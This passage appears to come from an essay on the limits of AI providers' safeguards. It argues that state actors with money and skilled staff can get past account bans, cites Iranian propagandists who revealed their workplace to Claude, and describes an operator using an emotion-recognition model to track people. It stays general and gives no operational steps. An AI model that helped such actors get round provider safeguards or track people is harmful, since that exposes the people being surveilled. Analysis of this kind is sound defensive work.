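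The argument probably doesn't hold for states. A security service can pay $300 or assign an employee to the problem for a week, and its staff don't fear prosecution at home for this work. States still make mistakes, as the Iranian propagandists did when they told Claude where they worked. Losing access to the best models can also hinder them, especially in work that needs the newest abilities. But a provider shouldn't count on stopping a state that has time and skilled staff, and closing an account won't stop a state that no longer needs it.

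Technical defences are weakest against an operator who misuses its own system, such as a camera owner who buys an emotion-recognition model and uses it to track people. The owner doesn't need a jailbreak or a second account, and controls the computers and their records. The vendor could keep the model on its own servers and return only the emotion scores, which would deny the owner the more revealing internal features. But the vendor would still receive ordinary video and a permitted request, and the owner could compare the scores on a computer the vendor never sees.
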